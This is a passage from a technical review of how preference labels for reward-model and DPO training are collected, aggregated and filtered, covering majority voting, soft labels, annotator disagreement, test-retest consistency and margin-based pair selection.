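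Larger models also needed fewer good labels. Between 256 and 1,024 good labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge of a set of exam questions, but not reliably enough for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten. These results favour label quality over quantity, but only for questions whose answers the model has mostly learned already. A model may not have already learned which of two unfamiliar answers a particular group of people would prefer.

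Labelling each item several times and taking the majority answer can make weak labels accurate if their errors are independent. If nine annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time. At these prices, nine weak labels would cost slightly less than one good label and be nearly as accurate. Nine labels from the same small model would mostly repeat its first answer, so taking the majority would add little accuracy.

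### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Collecting more items does not average out systematic errors, so cleaner labels should help most where errors are systematic, but the evidence supports this only for certain kinds of systematic error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematic shifts in how the rating scale was used had little effect on reward models trained on *HelpSteer2* ratings. Their accuracy on a standard test stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered accuracy to 75.7%. The test measures whether the better response is ranked first, and an annotator who rates everything one point too low still ranks it first.

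Systematic errors do the most harm when most labels on some type of item are wrong. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the reward model's signal. Reversing the same number of labels on the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact. Gao and colleagues also concentrated errors on close pairs, but found that they did no more harm than evenly spread errors. The results are compatible because Gao and colleagues kept each label on a close pair more likely to be right than wrong, so correct labels on similar pairs could outweigh the errors. Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs, so the model was trained on consistently wrong answers for them. Annotators who merely guess on close pairs would be nearer to Gao and colleagues' case.

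A majority vote makes the labels worse on items that most annotators get wrong, as in the earlier example of longer answers. Those items need a better source of judgement, which a project may be able to afford only by labelling fewer items.

Asking annotators to confirm their own choices is a poor substitute for an independent second label. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected response labeled as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time.

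Repeated labels from one AI judge raise a related problem, because they measure the judge's consistency rather than its agreement with people. Suppose a judge has a settled opinion on every pair, this opinion matches most people's preference on 75% of pairs, and the judge gives it 90% of the time. Its answers on two separate occasions will match on 82% of pairs. If a project treats these answers as labels from two independent annotators, the formula implies that 98.8% of the matching labels are correct. Only 74.4% of them actually match most people's preference, compared with 70% of single answers.

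Consistency may be more informative than this if judges are inconsistent mainly on close pairs. Devine's comparison with a random half suggests that the consistent rankings were more useful for training. But Devine set GPT-4 to give its most probable answer each time, so much of the variation between rounds probably came from the order of the responses and comments. Reordering exposes that bias, but not a preference for longer answers or for GPT-4's own style. Devine suggests combining several judges, and Yeh and Li's results with a committee of reward models give this some support. Removing the pairs that the committee flagged as mislabelled raised the average reward on all four datasets, whereas removing those flagged by a single judge, GPT-4o, lowered it on one. Reward models trained on similar data can still share a bias, however, so they need to be checked against a sample of human labels.

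## The case for collecting several labels and keeping the disagreement

The arguments for single labels and for filtering both assume that when two people disagree about a pair of responses, at least one of them has made a mistake. A third view is that many dissenting labels accurately record what people want. Someone who turns to a chatbot after a bereavement may want religious comfort or may find it intrusive, so ten annotators who split six to four over such a reply have recorded a real difference in preferences. On this view, several labels per item are worth the money, but a project that keeps only the majority label, or discards the item, loses some of the information it paid for.

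### Training on every label

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on each label separately. If two of three annotators prefer response A, the item enters the training data three times, twice with A as the winner and once with B. A soft label holds the same information in one record, the share of annotators on each side. If s is the share who preferred A and P is the reward model's probability that a person prefers A, the loss is

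$$L = -s\log P - (1-s)\log(1-P)$$

This loss is the average of the losses on the separate labels, so the two versions train a model in the same way if every item has the same number of labels. The loss is lowest when P equals s. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, this means that the loss on a two-to-one split is lowest at a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. If the split is replaced with a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would if the labels had been unanimous.

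Voting also exaggerates the average preference. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more cautious of two answers. A majority of three annotators will choose the cautious answer 78% of the time, and a majority of nine will choose it 90% of the time. This is useful if the other 30% are mistaken, but otherwise adding annotators makes the majority labels less representative of what people prefer.

Collecting one label per item avoids this problem, because across many similar items about 70% of the labels will favour the cautious answer. The objection to voting therefore doesn't by itself justify paying for repeat labels. Measuring how people divide on a particular item does require repeats, and many of them, because with a 70–30 split three annotators will all agree 37% of the time.

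If the dissenting labels are errors, theory mostly favours voting. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, compared training on separate labels with training on one combined label, assuming that each item has a true label and that annotators err independently. For each approach they derived an upper limit on how far the trained classifier falls short of the best possible one. They conclude that separate labels are preferable when error rates are high or annotators are few. For ordinary training losses, separate labels have the lower limit only if

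$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\eta^{-1/2}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here α is how much combining the labels lowers the error rate, N is the number of items, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and η (at least 1) measures how much information the repeats add.

The left side is never smaller than α, which makes the condition hard to meet. At an error rate of 20%, a three-way vote lowers the error by 9.6 points, and with δ at 5%, separate labels can have the advantage only in datasets of up to about 160 items. At an error rate of 45%, the limit rises to about 2,400 items, but most preference datasets are larger. A companion result on the variance of the loss always favours separate labels. All of these results are worst-case bounds that may be far from actual performance, and they don't apply to items without a true label.

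### Reward models that can represent a split

A soft label of 50–50 can mean that everyone thinks the two responses are equally good, or that half the annotators love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so the difference between the scores comes out as zero in both cases.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that instead predicts a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. If p_A(i) is the probability that A gets rating i, the probability that A beats B is

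$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_i p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j)$$

A wide distribution indicates uncertainty, and one with two peaks can show that a response divides people. In the Bradley-Terry model, a special case of the continuous version, every response's distribution has a single peak of the same shape.

The formula treats the two ratings as independent, so it misses any correlation between them. Suppose half of all people would rate A at 9 and B at 3, and the other half the reverse. Even with the correct distribution for each response, the formula predicts that A wins 25% of the time, B wins 25%, and they tie 50%, although nobody is indifferent. The distributions show that both responses are divisive, but not that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. The model's accuracy was 2.9% to 7.4% higher than that of earlier reward models on benchmarks that test whether a model picks the designated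 winner, but this is not evidence that its distributions match the way people divide.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids the independence problem by training several reward functions. For each pair of responses, the proportion of functions that score A higher should match the proportion of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer A, seven out of ten functions should score it higher. The method uses disagreements as soft labels and does not require a record of who gave which label. The paper also proves that a small set of functions can accurately represent a diverse population.

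This is the method with the clearest use for repeated labels, because its target is how the labels split on each pair, which a single label can't show. It produces a separate language model for each reward function, so the developer still has to decide which users get which model.

### Five rules for the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on keeping disagreement, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other traits. The 1,761 prompt-response pairs averaged about 3.1 raters each.

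Ali and colleagues then applied five rules to the toxicity ratings and used DPO to train seven language models on each resulting dataset to prefer responses with lower toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the untrained models. The middle column is deduced from the rules because neither the paper nor its supplement gives the training set sizes.

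| Rule | Ratings left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, breaking ties at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that majority voting and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives.

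The consensus result only weakly supports that conclusion. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so the filter can have kept only about 15% of them. The filter changed both which responses were used and how many, and a model trained on 260 random responses might have improved just as little. Ali and colleagues report no such control, though in Devine's experiment the consistent half of the data did beat a random half. The 85% also counts any difference on the scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree", so this filter was much stricter than one on two-way choices would be.

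The three rules that leave one rating per response make a fairer comparison, although the number of training pairs may still have differed because two responses with equal ratings give no preference. Averaging did far better than voting and almost as well as keeping everything. A dissenting rating can change an average, while it often can't change the result of a vote, but averaging still doesn't preserve the disagreement. Ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, and so do two ratings of 3, so the model is trained on the same value in both cases.

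A simpler explanation is that majority voting wastes information on a five-point scale. If three people give ratings of 1, 2 and 5, no rating has a majority, so the method picks one of them at random. It does the same when a response has only two raters and they disagree. Majority voting was therefore often the same as keeping one person's rating, which fits the small difference between the results of the two methods. On a two-way choice, three annotators always produce a majority, so the 53% advantage may not carry over to ordinary preference data.

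The experiment shows that extra ratings helped, since keeping all 5,475 ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.1 more than keeping one for each of the same responses. It doesn't show that repeat ratings were the best use of the budget, because nobody trained a model on 5,475 different responses with one rating each.

The outcome is also narrow, a single trait scored by one AI judge. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the judge 85% of the time on average across toxicity and emotional awareness, give or take about 10 points. A model can lower its toxicity score by giving blander answers, without better reflecting its raters' range of views.

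Another experiment by Ali and colleagues is better evidence that ratings contain real differences between people, because it used equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. These effects are small next to the differences between the five rules. People within each group also disagreed a great deal (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44), so a project that kept only each group's average would lose most of the variation.

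### Dividing a budget between people and shared prompts

A project to record differences between people has to balance asking many people the same question against learning a lot about each person. Meta's Community Alignment dataset does some of both. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose the best of four responses each time (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Their instructions were to follow their own opinions and not to guess what the company might value.

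Annotators started with prompts the team had written, many of which other people also judged, and then wrote their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which accounts for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total. The share of comparisons on team-written prompts may be much higher, but it can't exceed half, because every conversation had at least two turns and annotators wrote all the prompts after the first. The shared prompts show how people divide on the same question, and the annotators' own prompts cover more of what people ask.

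Even ten labels give only a rough estimate of how a population splits. If the population is evenly divided between two responses, ten randomly chosen people will split seven to three or more unevenly 34% of the time. These errors average out across thousands of prompts, but the split on any one prompt is unreliable.

The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, an earlier dataset of preferences from 1,500 people. A model can learn a person's taste from many of their labels, even if nobody else has judged the same items. For personalisation, recording who gave each label may be more useful than collecting repeat labels for the same item.

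Collecting several labels also helps little if the responses are all alike. In a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15,000 people in the same five countries chose between responses that expressed different values, and their choices varied widely within each country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts, nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Annotators who see four such answers can't record a preference for a more traditional one.

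For Community Alignment, the team therefore had one model write several responses at once and instructed it to represent diverse values. Tests on PRISM's prompts, in which an AI judge chose the preferred responses, suggest that this makes a large difference. When the judge favoured traditional values, DPO on responses from ordinary sampling left an 8-billion-parameter model no more traditional than before, with a win rate of 49% against its original version. With the more varied responses, the win rate was 81%. These tests varied the responses and not the number of labels, so they don't measure the effect of having several annotators label the same items.

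### When more than one answer is acceptable

Annotators can also disagree when they find both responses acceptable but have to choose one, and the split vote looks just like a conflict of values. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice. They gave 20 Malaysian participants 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects, with three responses to each, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963.

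On 79% of prompts, at least two responses each had approval from two or more of the three participants. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. Chua and colleagues call these discarded responses a hidden consensus, and argue that the usual procedure identifies the most widely accepted response rather than the full set of valid ones.

The 79% shows that participants were generous, but not that they agreed on which responses deserved approval. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each acceptance were an independent random event with that probability, two or more responses would still get majority approval on about 80% of prompts.

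Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner for each prompt made the responses labelled A look dominant. This may be mostly an effect of how the analysis broke ties. A won 57 of the 107 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. Forty-four prompts had a tie for first place. If responses were accepted at random and ties went to the alphabetically first label, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19.

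Individual participants' choices are better evidence. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one of the three responses, and that figure doesn't depend on any voting rule. Participants also had to give reasons, and the published examples are sensible, so they thought about at least some of these approvals. The exact percentage won't generalise, because there were only 20 participants and the prompts were chosen to be contentious, but it is plausible that many forced choices are between two acceptable answers.

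For those items, a soft label near 50–50 correctly trains a reward model to score the two responses about equally. A majority label would train it on a difference that hardly exists. Discarding the item does less harm than using a majority label, but leaves the model with no evidence that the responses are equally good. Only separate ratings of each response can distinguish items where everyone accepts both responses from items where each half of the annotators rejects the other half's choice.

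### What a single model can do with disagreement

People who favour filtering can reply that a single model still has to give one answer. If 60% of people prefer A, a reward model trained on either soft labels or majority votes will score A higher, and training will then push the language model towards A.

The size of that push can be worked out for the simplest case. RLHF and DPO usually include a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If A and B are equally likely at the start and a share s of people prefer A, the fully trained model's odds of giving A are

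$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With s at 60% and β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which matches the population. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds are about 58 to 1. The model will then almost never give the answer the minority wanted, even though the soft label correctly recorded that minority as 40%.

Soft labels can nevertheless change what a single model does when preferences conflict. Suppose 95% of people prefer answers that avoid a dangerous suggestion, and 55% prefer answers in a chatty style. If a model has to choose between a safe, formal answer and a dangerous, chatty one, soft labels give safety far more weight, whereas majority labels from a large panel would record both preferences as nearly unanimous. To serve the 45% who dislike the chatty style, though, the developer has to do more, such as letting users choose or training several models.

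The other objection is that keeping every label also keeps the careless ones. If a share c of annotators click at random and a share s of the rest prefer A, the expected soft label is

$$(1-c)s + \frac{c}{2}$$

If c is 20%, a preference that every attentive person shares will look like a 90–10 split. A developer who takes that split to reflect the population will infer a minority that doesn't exist, and in a calibrated set of ten reward functions, one would represent random clicks. A majority vote among three labels would cut the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.8%.

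Projects that keep disagreement usually screen people instead of items. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving uniform answers, so even their "keep every rating" dataset had been filtered. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators. One of their checks used items on which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. This catches people who aren't reading without excluding those with unusual tastes, whereas removing the annotators who agree least with others would exclude both.

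However, attentive people also make mistakes, and screening doesn't remove those mistakes. In OpenAI's summarisation project, most of the disagreement behaved like independent error. The case for keeping every dissenting label is much weaker for a task like that than for advice about grief or religion.

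## What the discarded items contain, and whether models learn from them

Whether a disagreement filter improves a dataset depends on why annotators disagreed about the items it removes. The conflicting labels alone don't show the reason, so finding it takes other evidence, such as a close reading of the items or a second label from the same annotator.

### Four reasons for a split vote

A slip is a choice that the annotator would correct on a second look, such as one made after misreading a response. In a near-tie, the two responses are about equally good and something minor decides the choice. An ambiguous prompt leads annotators to judge the responses against different interpretations of the request. Sometimes annotators understand the request in the same way but have different tastes or values.

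| Cause of the split | Would the same person repeat the choice? | What would more annotators show? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually not | A clear majority |
| Near-tie | About half the time | A roughly even split |
| Ambiguous prompt | Yes, if they read the prompt the same way again | A split that a clearer prompt would remove |
| Different tastes or values | Yes | A split that remains however clear the prompt is |

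Another label is worth collecting only when the original label was an accidental error. If the two responses are nearly tied, the accurate record is a tie. If the prompt is ambiguous, the best response may be a clarifying question, which annotators can't choose if neither response asks one.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how slips may happen. Three people judged each of 1,000 items from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with the text blurred except where they placed the mouse. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses, where they could easily miss an error. They reread something in 54% of trials, and agreement was higher in those trials. Agreement was lower when participants read for a long time and moved often between sections, probably because people hesitate over close pairs. If that holds up, a project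 could use reading times to choose which items need a second label, without first buying one for every item.

### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. For HelpSteer2, the team obtained the individual ratings, including those for pairs omitted from the published version because of high disagreement. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

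The team then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
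| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each dataset's working set had only 100 pairs, so the larger shares are uncertain by around 10 points. The shares also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals are much more common there. Filtering out disagreements in such a dataset would remove many of the examples about when and how to refuse.

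Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table only partly supports this. It shows that split pairs usually differ in some way that people could reasonably care about, but most response pairs differ in length or format, including many that annotators agree on. Two people might split over a long and a short answer because each has a stable preference, or because neither cares much and both choose arbitrarily. Someone reading the pair would attribute the split to length in both cases.

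Ordinary error could also explain a figure as high as 39%. Four annotators who share the same preferences, but each err independently on 12% of two-way choices, would disagree on about 40% of pairs. The 11% of pairs with strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of differences in taste, since a slip is less likely to produce a strong preference. But some annotators may choose strong ratings readily.

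### Asking the same person again

Test-retest agreement also helps to estimate how far people's preferences really differ. Let R be the test-retest agreement and A the agreement between two annotators. If everyone has the same underlying preferences and only inconsistency makes them differ, A should equal R. If A is lower, some of the disagreement comes from stable differences. Suppose that two people's underlying preferences match on a share m of pairs, and that everyone is equally inconsistent on all pairs. Then

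$$A = mR + (1-m)(1-R), \qquad m = \frac{A + R - 1}{2R - 1}$$

If two annotators agree 73% of the time and each repeats 85% of their own choices, their underlying preferences match on about 83% of pairs (m) and differ on about 17%. If each repeats only 73% of their own choices, m is 100%, and their inconsistency alone can explain the disagreement.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people after three days, and they made the same choice 68.0% of the time. Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would agree with each other only 68% of the time, slightly less often than InstructGPT's annotators did. So inconsistency could, in principle, account for all the disagreement in a typical preference dataset.

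This study doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, once with facts about the user and once without, so many pairs may have been close. A participant who answered "about the same" the second time also counted as inconsistent. With 75 comparisons, the 68% is uncertain by about 11 points, or more if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others.

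After three days, the participants repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%). Near-ties would produce this pattern, although a 15-point gap between groups this small could be due to chance. Because about a quarter of the strong preferences also changed, a project that keeps only strongly stated preferences will remove some of the inconsistency but not all of it.

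A longer interval between ratings adds another source of change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), leaders of disability organisations rated how well images represented their communities, from 1 to 5. One leader re-rated some of the images six months later. Quadratic-weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most ratings that changed moved by one point.

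The researchers looked at images whose ratings had changed and found them no more ambiguous than the others. They attribute the changes to raters becoming more or less sensitive to particular errors. This is a shift in one person's standard, rather than a slip or a difference between people. Relabelling months after the first round may therefore produce conflicting labels even if every judgement was careful. Repeating some items after a few days and others after a few months would show how much the standard had moved.

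### Telling noise from rival camps

Without repeat answers, researchers can still look for patterns in who disagrees with whom. Zhu and colleagues did this for the *TASTE* designers, who worked in two groups of five and ranked four images for each prompt. They used three statistics to distinguish between three possible explanations for low agreement: the designers ranked at random, they shared a weak preference obscured by individual noise, or they belonged to camps with different tastes.

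Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so random rankings average 0. For the designers, it averaged between 0.10 on colour harmony and 0.22 on whether the image contained the right text. This means that two designers put 55% to 61% of image pairs in the same order on average. The team's reference data on films and sushi had similar values.

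The second statistic is the size of the majority on each pair of images. The designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs and split three to two on 47%, compared with 6% and 62.5% for five people choosing at random. The designers were therefore not ranking at random, but a unanimity filter would still have discarded five pairs in six.

The third is how often majorities form a cycle, in which most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. Three equal camps with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B would produce a cycle. Random rankings produce one on about 21% of prompts, so a higher rate would suggest camps and a lower rate would suggest a shared order. The observed rates were between 6% and 15% on all nine criteria, but the difference from 21% was statistically significant on only four. Zhu and colleagues rule out camps and conclude that the designers shared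 a weak preference.

However, the cycle test can't rule out two camps. If three of the five designers share one ranking and the other two share another, the three outvote the two on every pair. The majority then follows the larger camp's ranking, so no cycle can occur. Two camps therefore lower the cycle rate, just as a shared preference does. Kendall's tau does rule out two camps with exactly opposite rankings, because tau would then average −0.2. But if the two camps' rankings were unrelated, tau would average 0.4, and individual noise could easily lower that to the observed values.

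Comparing individual designers gives the team's conclusion better support. In one group, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria, and in the other, one designer was in that pair on three of four. This looks more like one outlier in each group than two camps. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving an outlier's labels less weight or collecting a second round, and advise against excluding the person. A second round by the same designer would be more informative here, because getting the same answers again would indicate unusual taste rather than carelessness.

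### Labels with no preference behind them

Asking whether a label is an error or a sincere preference assumes that the annotator had a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have none. They draw on survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random from one interview to the next. People tend to answer when asked, even if they have no opinion.

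The paper distinguishes four kinds of response. A non-attitude has no preference behind it, and the authors would exclude it or give it little weight. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may change when something else seems relevant, and the authors would interpret it with caution. A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or interface, and they would fix the task. They recommend methods that preserve disagreement only for genuine preferences, which are stable over time and don't depend on wording.

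They tested this on existing ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. The team then classified 44 cases with gaps that large in which the prompt and response were exactly the same. They judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% does not apply to ratings in general. The team also inferred the category from the content, so widely varying ratings of a greeting counted as a non-attitude, while similar variation on a controversial question counted as a constructed preference.

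In PluriHarms, a dataset on harmful requests, people rated two wordings of the same request. Their two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time and differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave the maximum rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction rather than averaging out. Another explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent people would favor severe raters, and the changed verdicts would not necessarily be more accurate.

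Screening for consistency would keep a person with an unusual but steady view, whereas a disagreement filter removes many of that person's items. A disagreement filter also keeps about half of the two-way choices on which neither annotator has an opinion, because their answers match by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether screening for consistency improves reward models.

### How reward models score split items

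Whether split items stay in the training data would matter less if models could recognise them on their own. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models based on Llama-3 8B could do so. An ideal reward model would give similar scores to two responses that divide people, but the trained models scored them about as far apart as responses in pairs on which annotators agreed.

Training on every label separately did not solve the problem, although in theory it should bring the scores of two responses closer together when annotators are evenly split between them. It mainly made the model less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for its favoured response fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with all labels. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%.

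The team also measured how well a small score gap identifies the pairs with strongly diverging preferences. When one such pair was compared with a random high-agreement pair, the Bradley-Terry models gave the diverging pair the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. One plausible reason is that people often disagree about length and format, while a reward model can learn a strong average preference about both.

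A reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores, described by a mean and a variance, did somewhat better. It is trained to match its predicted shares of strong preferences, slight preferences and ties to the annotators' labels. It picked out the diverging pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models. A version that predicts the full distribution of ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The team suggests using such predictions to find divisive items without buying several labels for each one. Even at 65%, a filter based on them would remove many items that annotators agree on.

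On MultiPref, the AI judge named a winner about as often for diverging pairs (73.8%) as for high-agreement pairs (73.1%). When annotators disagreed over whether to prefer a response that complied with a request or one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. Replacing divided annotators with such a judge would therefore set a policy on refusals that nobody had deliberately chosen.

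### Large margins or small ones

Several studies test whether models learn more from clear pairs or close ones. They measure closeness by the margin, the gap between the scores a model gives the two responses.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, favour clear pairs. ("Consistent" in the title means that the margins are of similar size across the dataset, not that annotators agreed.) They trained a reward model on about 120,000 of Anthropic's human-labelled pairs and used it to calculate each pair's margin. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest margins and, as a control, on random subsets of the same size. Finally, they trained language models with each new reward model and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the responses people had preferred. The table gives the win rates for the best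 subset of each kind.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The last two columns are somewhat optimistic because they show the best of several subset sizes, but the large-margin subsets also beat random ones at nearly every size. The best results came from keeping 40% to 60% of the pairs. The filter also helped DPO, raising its win rate from 66.8% with all pairs to 73.6%.

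The paper also offers a theoretical reason to prefer large margins. If a share p of people would choose the preferred response and the reward model's score gap is Δ, the loss on a single label differs from the loss on the true split by

$$(1-p)\,|\Delta|$$

Lin and colleagues average p and Δ separately and conclude that the error is smallest when p is high and varies little. But p and Δ are closely related in a good reward model, which gives an evenly divided pair a gap of zero. The error for that pair is also zero, and the error is largest when p is about 78%. The experiments therefore support the filter better than the theory does.

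Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, reached the opposite conclusion. They generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts and used margins to decide which pairs to label. They calculated the margins from the language model they were training, since DPO implies a score for each response based on how much more probable training has made it. With the same number of labels, the smallest-margin pairs gave better results than random pairs, and the largest-margin pairs gave worse ones. Adding the remaining 5,000 pairs to the 15,000 with the largest margins raised the win rate significantly, whereas adding the remaining 5,000 to the 15,000 with the smallest margins lowered it. Over several rounds of labelling and training, choosing small-margin pairs kept improving the model, while random selection improved it little or not at all.

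*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also selects pairs by their difficulty for the model. On one human preference dataset and three synthetic ones, this method worked better than five other selection methods with the same amount of data. Training on the 10% of pairs it selected beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

### A small margin is not a noisy label

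Separating the model's uncertainty from the annotators' makes the two results easier to reconcile. A small margin means the model gives the two responses similar scores. Annotators may also find the responses similar, or they may all see a clear difference that the model hasn't learned to detect yet, such as a factual error. In the second case, the label is both reliable and informative. A noisy label, which another annotator or the same one on another day might well contradict, can occur on a pair with any margin.

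Yang and colleagues' labels had no such noise because they came from a reward model standing in for human annotators, which gives the same answer every time, however close the responses are. People are much less reliable on close pairs. If the true score gap is 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model implies that only 55% of people choose the better response, so by the (1 − 2e)² formula, a label is worth about 1% of an error-free one. With a true gap of 2, 88% choose the better response and a label is worth 58%.

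Lin and colleagues' data contain evidence of this noise. They had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. When they trained reward models on the small-margin pairs first, accuracy fell below 50%. Dropping those pairs removed labels that were, at best, close to random.

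Noisy labels on close pairs can still be useful. The (1 − 2e)² formula measures how well labels show which response is better, but a reward model also has to learn how much better it is. For that, the information in one Bradley-Terry label is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This is highest at an even split, and is 0.25 for a true reward gap of 0.2 and 0.10 for a gap of 2. Across many similar pairs, the model can learn from conflicting labels that the responses are about equally good, but only if it averages over the labels instead of memorising each one.

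Lin and colleagues had to label every pair before choosing which to keep, so their method improves an existing dataset but doesn't reduce labelling costs. Yang and colleagues chose the pairs first and labelled only those. However, their margins were only a rough guide to whether the model was right. Before labelling, the model's preferred response was the right one for about 55% of small-margin pairs and 61% to 63% of large-margin pairs. The labels on large-margin pairs were therefore almost as hard for the model to predict as those on small-margin pairs, so the value of surprising labels can explain only part of the difference in results. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on large-margin pairs may also have led the model to overfit to pairs it was already confident about.

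Neither study tests a disagreement filter. Zhang and colleagues found that score gaps don't identify the pairs that divide people, so a large-margin filter could keep many of them. Lin and colleagues checked GPT-4's agreement with itself, which is different from agreement between people with different tastes. The closest test is still Devine's comparison with a random half of the data. It used an AI judge's rankings, but Ali and colleagues' test on human ratings had no such control.

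### Moderate margins

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs with moderate score margins worked best. An AI judge, Llama-3.1-70B, scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on equally sized sets of pairs with different margins. Margins of 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than margins of 1, and 5.4 points higher than margins of 4 or more. The main findings held with another set of prompts and a different AI judge.

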